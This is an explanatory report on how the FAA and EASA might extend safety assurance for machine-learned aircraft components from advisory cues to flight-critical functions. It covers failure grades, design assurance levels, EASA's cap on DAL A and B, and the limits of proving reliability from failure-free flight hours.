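# Extending safety assurance for machine-learned aircraft systems from advisory tools to flight-critical functions

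## How aviation grades failures and what learned software changes

Safety assurance is the evidence and analysis an aircraft maker uses to show a regulator that a design's risks are acceptable. The regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. Both have decades of experience with software that engineers write by hand to meet written requirements. Manufacturers now bring them software whose behaviour comes from training on data. This is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with numerical settings, called weights, that are determined by training. Both regulators plan to approve learned components first where a mistake matters little, then work up to functions whose failure could destroy an aircraft.

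A hypothetical landing system illustrates the difficulty. A camera in the nose of an aircraft feeds a neural network, which estimates where the runway is. At first, the system only draws a cue on a display, while a pilot who can see the runway through the windscreen lands by hand. Later, the same network's output steers the aircraft onto the runway, and nobody on board or on the ground can take over. Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* shows a product close to the first version, landing guidance from the company Daedalean, being tested on a tablet in the cockpit of an Eclipse jet.

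### Five grades of failure

Aviation grades failures by their consequences. A failure condition is the effect of a malfunction on the aircraft and the people aboard, given the phase of flight, the weather and other circumstances. For large aeroplanes, the current US guidance is the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular that gives one acceptable way to comply with the rule on aircraft systems. It appeared a few days after the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a final rule that standardised the criteria for such assessments. The circular has five grades of failure condition, and each corresponds to a design assurance level (DAL), which sets how rigorously engineers must develop and check the function.

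| Failure condition | Typical effect | Ceiling on average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | None | E |
| Minor | Slightly thinner safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Significantly thinner margins or more work, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to work reliably, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million | B |
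| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | About 1 in a billion | A |

The European figures for the three most severe grades are the same, according to a summary by the training firm Sofema Aviation (2024).

The probability is an average, which engineers calculate by dividing the number of times they expect the failure condition to occur over the life of every aeroplane of the type by the total hours those aeroplanes will fly. If a type has 1,000 aeroplanes that each fly 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 60 million hours. At the ceiling for a major failure condition, the failure would occur about 600 times across the fleet, and more than half of the aeroplanes would never experience it. At the hazardous ceiling, it would occur about six times in the entire fleet. At the catastrophic ceiling, the expected number is 0.06, so the odds are roughly sixteen to one against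 it ever happening. The FAA uses "extremely improbable" to describe a failure condition that nobody anticipates during the total life of all aeroplanes of the type.

No one could observe a failure rate that low by testing a single part, so engineers reach it by combining parts. The FAA does not accept a design in which any single failure would be catastrophic, however reliable the part, so a catastrophe must require at least two failures. In a simple example from the FAA circular, the chance that one unit has already failed unnoticed is 1 in 1,000 and the remaining unit fails once in a million hours, so the combined rate is one in a billion per hour. Multiplying the two figures is valid only when the failures are independent, and under the circular, any set of failures that an applicant cannot show to be independent counts as one failure.

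The FAA began to set numerical targets for system failures in 1982, when aircraft were acquiring so many safety-critical systems that the older practice of checking for single faults no longer seemed enough. It has never relied on these targets alone. Meeting them provides some evidence of compliance, but not necessarily enough, so engineering judgment is also required.

To find the grade, an applicant carries out a functional hazard assessment early in the design. Engineers list the system's functions and work out what would follow if each one stopped or went wrong. For the landing aid in its first use, the cue might vanish from the display, and the pilot would carry on by eye. It might also stay on the display but point to the wrong place. Both count as failures, and the misleading cue is usually worse because nothing alerts the pilot to it.

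### Why ordinary software has no failure rate

This arithmetic suits parts that fail at random. A hydraulic pump has a failure rate because pumps wear out, and a manufacturer can count how often. Code does not wear out, but an error in it is there from the time someone writes it, and the program will produce the same wrong output whenever the same inputs and stored values recur. Chance affects only when they recur.

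The FAA therefore separates failures from errors. An error is a mistake, for example in the requirements, design or implementation, that may cause a failure but does not count as one. As a result, EASA explains in its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning, safety assessments treat only hardware as subject to random failure and assign no reliability figure to software itself. The digital part of the calculation usually covers the hardware that runs the code and the reliability of its inputs, but leaves out the code, much as if it contributed nothing. A second computer running the same program does not protect against a coding mistake, because both copies contain it.

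Engineers can test every state of a simple device. For a complex one, according to the FAA circular, they may be unable to determine all the states, or there may be too many tests to run. The FAA then accepts development assurance in place of exhaustive testing. This is planned, systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that engineers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. The worse a failure's possible effect on the aircraft, the more rigorous this work must be, and the development assurance level (DAL) expresses how rigorous. The industry standard DO-178C sets out the tasks for software, and ARP4754 sets them out for whole systems.

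A DAL is therefore a grade of the effort put into developing the software. When a regulator accepts level A software for a function whose failure would be catastrophic, it accepts an argument that development work of the required kind leaves few enough errors behind. Nobody has shown by measurement that the software fails less than once in a billion hours.

Much of that argument depends on traceability. Engineers start with what the aircraft must do, then derive what each system must do, what each item of hardware or software must do, and finally the code. At every step they show that the lower requirements cover the higher ones. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* states that developers must connect the software's behaviour to documented requirements and show by testing that it satisfies each of them. A reviewer can follow the chain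 in both directions and check why any piece of code is there.

### What training breaks

If programmers wrote a landing aid by hand, the chain would start with the requirement that the aircraft touch down inside the marked zone. To meet it, the camera system must report the sideways distance from the runway centreline to within a set number of metres. To do that, the software must find the two long edges of the runway and ignore any parallel taxiway. One person writes a routine that rejects taxiways, another reviews it, and a tester runs it on pictures of taxiways.

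The trained version has no such routine. The network may well reject taxiways, because its training images included plenty of labelled ones, but a reviewer could not point to any weight or group of weights that corresponds to the requirement. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, states that the links are broken. The designer cannot derive requirements that directly describe the network, and cannot validate them by showing that they cover the level above. Instead, the network itself, made up of thousands of weights that perform basic arithmetic, takes the place of the lowest-level requirements. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, still listed this difficulty among the ways in which learned systems differ from conventional software.

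Most of the existing method still applies to learned software. Engineers can grade failures as before, because a functional hazard assessment is based on what a function does for the aircraft, not on how it was built. A cue that points to the wrong place is equally dangerous whether a programmer or a training run produced it. The FAA also expects its existing rules for aircraft systems to be adequate for learned components, since those rules require only that equipment perform its intended function and that the designer reduce the effects of failure to an acceptable level. Once training is over, the network is a mathematical function. The FAA considers putting that function onto a chip entirely traditional work, which engineers can trace and test in the usual way up to the definition of the network.

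The link between the network's definition and the requirement it is meant to fulfil is still missing, and the whole argument for a DAL depends on it. A team can fully demonstrate that the chip computes what the weights prescribe and still be unable to explain why a network with those weights can detect runways.

Learned software also makes failure analysis harder. In a failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace the consequences upwards. For the landing aid, the list includes a dirty lens and a dead power supply. The network might also mistake a wet road at dusk for a runway and confidently report a runway in the wrong place. Engineers might anticipate that case, but the FAA warns that the anomalous behaviour of a learned component may not be identified, "or even identifiable". The agency regards this as the largest challenge. It uses the term innocuity,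 which roughly means that a system has no harmful behaviour beyond what its designers intended. It wants sustained research into the kinds of aberrant behaviour that learned systems exhibit, so that designers can at least allow for them.

For now, the FAA suggests heavy stress testing of the learned component by itself, then further tests in the system and in the aircraft. EASA has gone further towards a replacement. Its concept paper proposes learning assurance, which adapts the older definition to errors in the learning process. Applicants would have to show that they have found and corrected these errors, so that the component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance, continues to do so on new data, and tolerates disturbance. Much of this assurance depends on the data and on the operational design domain (ODD), the stated range of conditions in which the component is meant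 to work. For the landing aid, the ODD might specify the approach angles, the light and the types of runway.

Training also reintroduces error rates, which handwritten software did not have because a program either had bugs or did not. A network that finds the runway in 999 of 1,000 test images has an error rate of one in a thousand. EASA wants applicants to define performance measures for the learned component, and to identify the sources of uncertainty and limit their effects. The error rate can't go straight into the safety calculation beside the failure rate of a pump, because it is measured per image and describes only the test images. Converting it to a probability per flight hour requires assumptions about which images the aircraft will encounter and whether one bad image makes the next more likely. EASA's overall standard, which is hard to meet, is that the risk to people must be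 no higher than with an equivalent traditional system.

### Components that stop learning and components that do not

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed network. The FAA strictly distinguishes learned AI, which engineers train beforehand and leave unchanged in operation, from learning AI, which keeps changing.

If a component is frozen before use, the version that flies is the same one the regulator examined. The maker may train an improved version on images collected in service, but each new version has to go through safety assurance again before it goes into an aircraft. The FAA describes frozen components as fixed and deterministic. Like ordinary software, they give the same answer for the same image, so a network that misreads a certain runway in a certain light will misread it on every aircraft in the fleet.

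A frozen network can still perform worse when its surroundings change, as may happen when an airport installs new lights or repaints its markings. The FAA would handle this through the existing programme for tracking the safety of aircraft in service, as it would for any other system whose surroundings had changed. The developer has to consider from the outset the range of conditions likely over the product's life.

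For practical purposes, a learned component in a certified aircraft is frozen at approval. One that learned in flight would have no fixed version to approve, so the regulator would have to approve the learning itself, with some assurance that it cannot make the component worse. The FAA thinks this may take new regulations. In 2024 it expected the subject to stay at the stage of basic discovery for more than three years and gave it lower priority. EASA's guidance from that year covers only models that are frozen at the time of approval. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA describes its later proposal for detailed specifications as ruling out adaptive or continuous learning in safety-related systems.

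### Authority and criticality

A function's DAL depends on its criticality, which is how severe the consequences would be if it failed. The term "advisory" describes who acts, although people often use it as if it meant "low-risk".

The EASA concept paper uses a separate scale, called AI levels, to grade a system by how much of the work it does and how much authority the human keeps. The scale divides the work into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. The examples in the right-hand column apply the scale to the landing aid.

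| AI level | What the system contributes | Authority of the human | Landing aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather or analyse information | Full | Marks the runway on a display |
| 1B | Helps to choose between actions | Full | Recommends landing or going around |
| 2A | Acts automatically, under direction | Full | Flies the approach while the pilot checks each step |
| 2B | Decides and acts, under supervision | Partial | Shares the approach with the pilot and reallocates tasks on the way |
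| 3A | Decides and acts, with a human as safeguard | Limited, after an alert | Lands while a remote operator stands by |
| 3B | Decides and acts unsupervised | None | Lands with nobody able to take over |

A system's most advanced capability determines its level, which stays the same in every phase of flight. If the level is in doubt, the applicant takes the higher one. By 2026 EASA had added a Level 0 for systems that process information but have no direct interaction with a user and no link to a decision. Guidance for Level 3 is more recent. EASA (2026) released a first version for comment in June.

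The table does not refer to severity. EASA treats the AI level and the criticality of the application as separate dimensions, and both help to determine which objectives an applicant must meet. A Level 1A assistant, which only presents information, can therefore be safety-critical if wrong information could bring down the aircraft. The FAA circular contains an example from conventional systems, the warning light, which also only presents information. The FAA wants applicants to classify the loss of a failure warning as major unless they can show otherwise. If a fault would be catastrophic when nobody is warned of it, the combination of the fault and a failed warning must be extremely improbable.

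Collision avoidance is the starker case. The system on airliners tracks nearby aircraft and instructs the pilot to climb or descend when one comes too close. In its basic form it does not move the controls, and a learned version would rank no higher than Level 1B on EASA's scale. But the pilot has seconds to respond and little way to check the advice, since the other aircraft may be inside a cloud. A wrong instruction to descend could therefore cause a collision between two aircraft that would otherwise have missed each other. According to the FAA, the latest standard, ACAS X, uses weighted risk models developed through machine learning in place of an algorithm that designers had built around scenarios. Researchers have also tried neural networks in the same role.

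A highly autonomous system may not need a high level of assurance. A small drone may fly with a great deal of authority and little supervision, but it probably hurts nobody if it falls into a field. The FAA suggests that DAL D may be enough for systems on such aircraft even where a malfunction could lead to loss of control.

### The same network in two uses

Both scales apply to the landing aid. When it shows the cue on a display in clear weather, it is at Level 1A. If the cue points to the wrong place, the pilot sees that it disagrees with the runway outside and ignores it. This slightly increases workload, so a minor failure condition and DAL D look defensible. When the network steers and nobody can take over, the system is at Level 3B, and a wrong estimate close to the ground is catastrophic. The function then needs DAL A, where EASA will not at first accept learned components.

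An intermediate case is a pilot using the same display in fog. The software is the same, and so is the AI level, because the pilot still makes every decision and moves every control. But the pilot can no longer compare the cue with the runway, and may follow a wrong one into the ground. The fog therefore moves the display from one end of the criticality scale towards the other.

In the landing aid's first use, the grade stayed low because the pilot could see out of the window. The FAA allows applicants to take account of a crew's ability to notice a failure and limit its effects, but never as a substitute for sound design. The applicant has to verify that the crew will get an indication of the failure, will recognise it, and can reasonably be expected to act in time. The agency does not consider it feasible to put probabilities on crew errors. If the indications are recognisable and the workload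 is not excessive, the analysis assumes that the crew will respond as expected. The assessment therefore gives either full credit for the pilot's response or none, and the landing aid goes from full credit in its first use to none in its second.

The requirements on the network become stricter as the consequences of failure become more severe. For a minor failure condition, the FAA requires no probability calculation, and the reference figure is about one occurrence per thousand flight hours. For a catastrophic condition, the figure is one per billion flight hours, and no single failure may cause one. A product could therefore serve for years as a cue in clear weather without anyone having had to establish how often its network is wrong.

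The FAA intends to gain experience with learned components at low criticality and to raise the DAL as that experience grows. Its list of research still to be done includes ways "to scale from low-criticality advisory systems to safety-critical systems". By the time a manufacturer asks to let the landing aid steer, the aid may have thousands of flights behind it, good test results, a complete development file and satisfied pilots. The network could have the same weights as the one that drew the cue. How much of the evidence from drawing the cue still counts when the network steers?

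## The steps and limits that regulators have proposed

The FAA plans to extend learned components to more critical functions gradually and has stated no upper limit. EASA has set a limit, which it intends to revisit. Under either plan, a manufacturer can find out where to begin, but not how much evidence it needs to move to more critical functions.

### The FAA's gradual climb

In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA says that nobody can yet list the evidence a learned component needs. It believes the technology and its uses vary so much that a single guideline requiring one type of evidence might not be feasible. It therefore wants companies and its own engineers to learn from real projects, starting with functions whose failure would have minor effects. The FAA would allow more critical functions over time, "building up the DALs based on experience".

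The FAA also relies on what it calls the safety continuum, the range of risk that society accepts in different kinds of flying. People expect the most safety from scheduled airlines and less from experimental research flights and drones, so a company can try out a learned component on a research flight or a drone without the evidence an airliner would need. For this reason, the FAA suggests that DAL D may be enough for small drones.

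A maker can therefore work up to the airliner in two ways. It can keep the aircraft and take on functions whose failure would be more severe, or keep the function and move to aircraft that put more people at risk. Suppose the maker of the landing aid first uses its network in a small delivery drone to steer it onto a pad. Those flights would show what happens when the network's errors go straight to the controls, which flights with the cockpit cue could not show. But they would also involve another camera, lower speeds and no runway, and the development work would have met only the lightest requirements above DAL E.

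The FAA and the applicant agree on a method of compliance in an issue paper, which the agency can tailor to each project. Special conditions then record the resulting criteria for later applicants. Once several projects have dealt with a similar use, the FAA plans to write up the stable part of the approach as a certification position paper. Advisory circulars, the type of document that contains the five failure grades, would come later still. In 2024 the agency scheduled the first position papers for early 2026 and gave no date for a circular. For the end of 2024, it planned drafts of a policy statement telling applicants to disclose any use of AI early and a memo listing points to discuss with them. Around mid-2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics described the FAA and EASA as still developing guidance.

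At least one product has completed the issue paper process. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes a function from the avionics company Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A compact neural network does the work of an algorithm that needs far more computing. Collins chose a DAL D function so that it and the FAA could concentrate on the new types of evidence at little risk. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its ODD, an account of the training data and process, and test results. The two then agreed on how this evidence would satisfy the existing rules. The requirements were not relaxed for the network even though it was only one part of a larger piece of software. Cofer works for Collins, so this is partly the company's own account.

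The altitude function makes a good first project because its network replaces an existing algorithm, which engineers can run on any input to check the network's answers. This advantage has little to do with the function's low DAL. The FAA expects to see this kind of use often, along with networks that recognise features in an image and networks that perceive the aircraft's surroundings. No algorithm gives the correct runway position for every possible camera image, so engineers cannot check a landing aid in the same way. The FAA's lessons from Collins will therefore help more with other networks that replace a calculation than with a landing aid, even one at DAL D.

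The FAA does not define "experience", which could mean hours in service, completed approvals or years without an incident, and the roadmap contains no figure for any of these. The agency also does not specify whether the experience must come from the same product or only from the same type of network. It is aware of the gap, since it lists scaling up from advisory systems among its research needs. In July 2024, it thought that regulators might have common methods for highly critical functions in three to five years, between mid-2027 and mid-2029, given focused research. This forecast covers only the methods, and approvals would take longer.

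Two of the plan's goals are also in some tension. The FAA wants to learn from early projects how to assure critical functions, but it wants to keep the burden on those projects light, because heavy demands would discourage companies from starting. The less evidence a DAL D project has to produce, the less practice the agency gets in judging the kind of evidence it would need at DAL A.

### EASA's ceiling

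In its 2024 concept paper, EASA says it will at first accept only learned components that contain no items at "IDAL A or B / SWAL 1 or 2 / AL 1, 2 or 3". An item is a single piece of hardware or software, and IDAL is the DAL of an item rather than of a whole function. SWAL and AL are scales for ground systems such as air traffic control, and 1 is the strictest grade on each. EASA lines up the three scales in a table, which can be used to work out the effect of this limit.

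| Aircraft items (DAL) | Ground systems (AL) | Ground systems (SWAL) | Open to learned components at first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | No |
| B | 2 | No equivalent | No |
| C | 3 | 2 | On aircraft yes, on the ground no |
| No equivalent | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| D | 5 | 4 | Yes |

Read literally, EASA's cap allows DAL C items on aircraft but excludes the ground grades that EASA lists beside DAL C, and the passage that sets the cap doesn't explain the difference. Specialists in airborne systems seem to follow the literal reading. Bezzecchi and colleagues, for example, leave out the ground scales when they quote the rule and keep only the bar on A and B. If they are right, EASA will already consider a learned component whose failure would be classified as major, though an applicant at that level would do well to confirm this with the agency early.

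The cap depends on the consequences of failure, so it allows the landing aid's cue in clear weather but not in fog.

EASA adds that applicants should not lower the assurance level of items inside a learned component. In conventional design, the systems standard ARP4754 allows lower levels when a catastrophe requires two independent parts to fail. Engineers can then develop both at level B, or one at A and the other as low as C. Without EASA's rule, a manufacturer could stay under the cap by putting two separately trained networks into one component and arguing that neither needs the full level, because both would have to be wrong at once.

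The rule is less clear about a network guarded by a conventional device outside the learned component, because it refers only to items inside that component. Bezzecchi and colleagues read it broadly, to mean that a learned element gets no reduction for being a small part of a larger system and must meet the full rigour of its assigned level. If EASA allowed the reduction, a network at DAL C could contribute to a catastrophic function as long as a more trustworthy device monitored it.

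EASA says it set the cap because it has little experience of its guidance in operation and because nobody has an accepted way to show compliance with some of the harder objectives at the highest levels. It says it will revisit the limit when there is more experience with the techniques.

Approvals at DAL C and D will show EASA how its guidance works in practice, but they may do little to supply the missing methods. EASA scales its objectives to the assurance level and leaves some of them to the applicant's discretion at lower levels, so a DAL D project can succeed without anyone having worked out how to meet an objective that is compulsory only at DAL A. EASA expects to fill such gaps partly from research, including the MLEAP project, which studied how to show that training data are complete and that a model performs reliably on new inputs.

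Applicants must collect their experience in a usable form. Before a product enters service, EASA wants them to set target values, thresholds and evaluation periods for checking that their design assumptions hold. Once it is in service, they must watch for events and trends that could reduce safety margins. But these thresholds apply to individual products, and EASA does not mention them when it discusses revisiting the cap.

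### From guidance to rules

EASA began turning the concept paper, which is not law, into rules on 10 November 2025 with a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07. The rules are necessary because Article 108 of the European Union's AI Act brings requirements for high-risk AI into aviation regulation. EASA describes the notice as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, it covers systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them (Levels 1 and 2). Public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation.

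EASA based this rulemaking on the 2024 concept paper, which includes the cap, but it is unclear whether the cap will become part of binding rules. EASA worded it as a statement of what it would accept initially, and a temporary limit is easier to change in guidance than in a regulation. Manufacturers cannot plan on the cap being kept or dropped until the agency answers the comments and publishes its second proposal.

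In the meantime, EASA handles applications one at a time, using special conditions and certification review items (its counterpart to the FAA's issue papers). It draws on the concept paper for their content. Bezzecchi and colleagues, apparently writing in 2025, expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year. Dubois said the likely candidates were systems that warn of a runway overrun, followed by systems that detect other aircraft.

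EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It adds Level 3, reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from an explicit store of knowledge. Issue 02 covered only machine learning, mainly networks trained on labelled examples.

Proposed Issue 03 may also offer a new way to lower an assurance level. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the document's opening chapters, describes a provision for "net safety benefit". If an applicant can show that a learned system makes operations safer overall, it could develop the system to one level below the usual requirement. An EASA board would judge each case. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, and it could not take a system below a set minimum level.

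The post does not cover whether the cap excluding DAL A and B remains. A function with a hazardous failure condition normally needs DAL B, but a one-level reduction would bring it to DAL C. If EASA applied the cap to the reduced level, a learned component could perform such a function before anyone had found the missing methods. Functions that normally need DAL A would still be excluded, because the reduction would bring them only to DAL B.

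There is a reasonable argument for this. If a runway cue in poor visibility would prevent ten accidents for each one it caused, a regulator that refused it would protect passengers from the new accident but leave them exposed to the ten old ones. The estimate is the weak point, because knowing that the balance is ten to one requires knowing how often the cue is wrong, and development work at the higher level exists largely to find and remove such errors. An applicant would be using confidence in the product to justify doing less of the work that normally produces that confidence. This might still make sense where the benefit is very large and easy to measure, but in close cases the reasoning looks circular.

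According to the same post, EASA also wants to consider service experience, including "shadow operations" in which a system gathers real-world data. An operating record could then become part of the case for approval. This goes further than the FAA's roadmap, which uses service data mainly to detect faults and train improved versions. The post contains no figure for how much an operating record should count.

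EASA sets its timetable by AI level, not by DAL. It published guidance for Level 1 in December 2021, added Level 2 in March 2024 and proposed guidance for Level 3 in June 2026. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller for the agency, dates the current consolidation phase from 2024 to 2027, followed by a phase called "pushing barriers". These steps concern how much authority a system may have and which techniques it may use, so a manufacturer cannot infer from them when DAL B will open to machine-learned systems.

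### The joint industry standard

Regulators leave much of the detailed method to industry committees, in which they also take part. The FAA and EASA then accept the finished standard as one way to comply, as both did with DO-178C. For learned components, the European standards body EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE International are writing a joint standard, numbered ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE. It sets out a development process and connects it to the existing standards for systems, software and hardware.

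The standard is late. Bezzecchi and colleagues gave mid-2026 as the date of its first release. By June, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) gave a target of December. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) reports that on 2 October EUROCAE's page listed the document as a draft due for publication on 31 December 2026.

The standard's scope matters more than its delay. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first release will cover only items at DAL C and D, and that the committee has not agreed on even initial guidance for A or B. The standard will therefore have the same limit as EASA's cap for aircraft. This match is weak evidence that the cap is in the right place, because regulators sit on the committee and its members know what EASA will accept. However, research points to a similar limit. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that engineers have shown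 that learned components can fit conventional development processes up to DAL C in selected applications, such as a network that classifies runway signs. Above that level, the usual methods of checking are insufficient and AI needs its own methods.

Both regulators have reservations about the standard, so they may not accept it once it is published. EASA worried that the standard would come too late to support its rulemaking, and this has largely happened, since comments on the first proposal closed nine months before the new target date. EASA also insists that the standard continue to cover ground systems as well as aircraft. The FAA's more basic concern is that the committee has emphasized the development process too much and the finished network too little. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of the network, such as its expected error.

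Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that if EASA and the FAA do not converge, separate approvals could make learned components too expensive to be worth developing. They advise companies to design for whichever regulator is stricter on each point. A company that follows this advice and wants to sell in Europe would have to stay within EASA's ceiling even if the FAA set a higher one.

### Whether to set a ceiling

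EASA and the FAA are closer in practice than Bezzecchi and colleagues suggest when they describe EASA's approach as top-down and the FAA's as bottom-up. Both decide early projects case by case and want applicants to involve them early. On paper, EASA is the more permissive for now, because the highest level it allows for aircraft, DAL C, is one level above the FAA's suggested starting point.

An advantage of the FAA's approach is that it allows for differences between networks. A small network that reproduces a known calculation is much easier to check than a large one that interprets camera images. Under the FAA's plan, a company with an unusually simple network and strong evidence could propose a DAL B use and have the agency judge it on its merits. EASA's cap would exclude both kinds of network because it is based only on the consequences of failure, not on how well anyone understands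 the component. Working from real projects also keeps the FAA's criteria tied to actual products, whereas a limit fixed in advance has to rest on a guess about a technology that is changing quickly.

EASA's published cap has the advantage that the agency must announce and defend any decision to lift it. If the limit rose gradually instead, every step could look reasonable, because a function at DAL C with a good record does not seem very different from a proposed one at DAL B. The agency might then approve learned software for functions whose failure would be catastrophic without ever having asked whether it is fit for them. Companies also know what EASA would refuse before they spend years developing it. However, a cap may keep out a system that would have saved lives, which is presumably why the idea of net safety benefit has come up.

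Neither plan sets a test for moving to the next step. If "experience" is not defined, a regulator under commercial pressure might count any period without incidents as enough and move too soon. An overly cautious regulator could wait indefinitely, and no applicant could show that it was wrong.

Aviation has never had such a test, since regulators accept even level A software based on their judgment of the development work. This precedent gives little support for accepting learned components, because without traceability regulators have less evidence on which to base that judgment.

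A better answer is that by "experience" the regulators seem to mean mostly people learning how to assess this technology, and much less individual products building a record that qualifies them for more critical functions. The FAA hopes that early projects will give it and industry practice in developing, testing and assuring learned components, and EASA says that it lacks experience with its own guidance. On this reading, neither agency ever intended a clean record with the runway cue to qualify the same network to steer. The early projects would show which kinds of evidence expose errors, and regulators would then require those kinds when the stakes are higher.

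That plan is sensible and makes the lack of a numerical threshold easier to defend, but it works only if the early projects reveal errors. Many low-criticality projects may not, because a pilot who sees the runway will ignore a misplaced cue and may never report it. EASA's cap provides part of a usable test, since one can check whether an accepted method exists for every objective at DAL A and B. The FAA has nothing similar. Whatever the agencies mean by experience, a manufacturer seeking approval for a more critical function will still present its own product's record, and neither agency has published a rule for weighing it.

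## What failure-free flight hours can show

A manufacturer that wants its landing aid to steer the aircraft will probably start by citing the aid's hours in service without a failure. Statisticians have a standard method for calculating an upper bound on the failure rate from such a record. The same method can be used to work out which of the FAA's failure-rate limits a fleet could show it meets through flight hours alone.

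A program in service fails at some rate even though code does not wear out, because flights encounter the inputs it gets wrong more or less at random. If the landing aid misreads runways only when low sun shines on wet concrete, it fails as often as aircraft encounter those conditions. An operator that moves the landing aid to a rainier region therefore changes its failure rate, even if the network's weights stay the same.

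### Three divided by the hours

If failures occur at random, at a constant average rate of λ per flight hour, the chance of flying n hours without one is e^(−λn). A component that fails once every 1,000 hours on average has a 37% chance of completing its first 1,000 hours without a failure, so 1,000 failure-free hours are weak evidence against that failure rate. The chance of completing 3,000 hours without a failure falls to 5%.

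e^(−λn) equals 0.05 when λn is about 3 (2.996), so after n failure-free hours we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate λ is below 3/n. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that, if the true rate were above this limit, a record this clean would occur at most 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% probability that the component is good enough, which also depends on what people had reason to believe about it beforehand.

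The table applies the rule to the FAA's ceilings. The last column is for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 500 hours a year, or 500,000 hours in total.

| Failure condition | Ceiling per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | About 2 days |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | About 7 months |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 60 years |
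| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 6,000 years |

A single failure raises the 3 in the rule to about 4.7, so the fleet would need roughly 11 months to reach the major ceiling.

A larger fleet helps, but not enough to make the catastrophic ceiling practical to demonstrate. If 10,000 airliners each flew 3,000 hours a year, they would need one year of failure-free flight to show that a system meets the hazardous ceiling and a century to show that it meets the catastrophic one. For the smaller fleet, flight hours stop being a practical way to prove safety somewhere between major and hazardous, which is also where EASA has set its cap for aircraft. EASA gives other reasons for the cap, but this would also be a reasonable one.

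Self-driving cars give a sense of scale. Waymo reports more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which is 10.8 million hours at an assumed average of 25 miles per hour. If there had been no failures in that time, the 3/n rule would put the failure rate below about 2.8 in 10 million per hour. That bound is nearly three times the hazardous ceiling and about 280 times the catastrophic one. At the same speed, the cars would have to cover 75 billion miles without a failure to show that they meet the catastrophic ceiling.

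Waymo's record is good but not failure-free. The company estimates that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, regardless of fault. That is 841 fewer crashes, which implies that roughly 185 did happen.

The assumed speed comes from Strigini (2021), who uses it to explain an estimate by Kalra and Paddock at the RAND Corporation. They calculated that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it causes no more deaths per mile than the average American driver. Waymo's cars have driven almost exactly that distance. That would be about enough to show this for a car if nobody had died, but it is hundreds of times too little for an aircraft.

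### Two papers from 1993

Two papers published in 1993 made this argument for software in general. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a limit ten times stricter than the FAA's hourly ceiling. A tester running one copy would expect to wait 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would still be 114 years, and fault-tolerant computers were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten.

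Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then looked for shortcuts. One was to fix each bug as it appears, plot the falling failure rate, and extend the line. They tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. Extending the line, they found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

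Bugs that cause frequent errors turn up early, so those that remain rarely cause one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running, or about 44 million hours. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft would take nearly 90 years, on average, to encounter one such fault. If the fault's effect were catastrophic, it would still occur about 23 times as often as allowed.

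Faster testing is a more promising shortcut, and Butler and Finelli accept that it can work for programs that rarely run. If a program runs once a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, a tester could cover the required number of cases in 1.3 years. The Collins altitude function might be a similar case, since it need not run constantly and engineers have an algorithm to check its answers. But a network that guides an aircraft onto a runway has to read several images a second. Flight control systems take about ten inputs a second or more, and at that rate faster testing saves no time.

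Littlewood and Strigini found that, for an observer with no prior opinion of a program, the chance of it surviving another t hours after t₀ failure-free hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of getting through the next 1,000, and about a 9% chance of getting through the next 10,000. If the landing aid's fleet flew its first 500,000 hours without a failure and had another 60 million to go, the chance of finishing without one would be under 1%.

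People know something about a component before they fly it, so Littlewood and Strigini let the observer bring a prior opinion. In the simplest case of their formula, this opinion works like extra hours added to the record. Suppose a regulator wants even odds that a component will survive the next million hours but will pay for only 1,000 hours of testing. The regulator must then start with an opinion worth 999,000 hours, so the test supplies a thousandth of the total. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even if a program met such a target, nobody could know that it had until after a very great deal of use.

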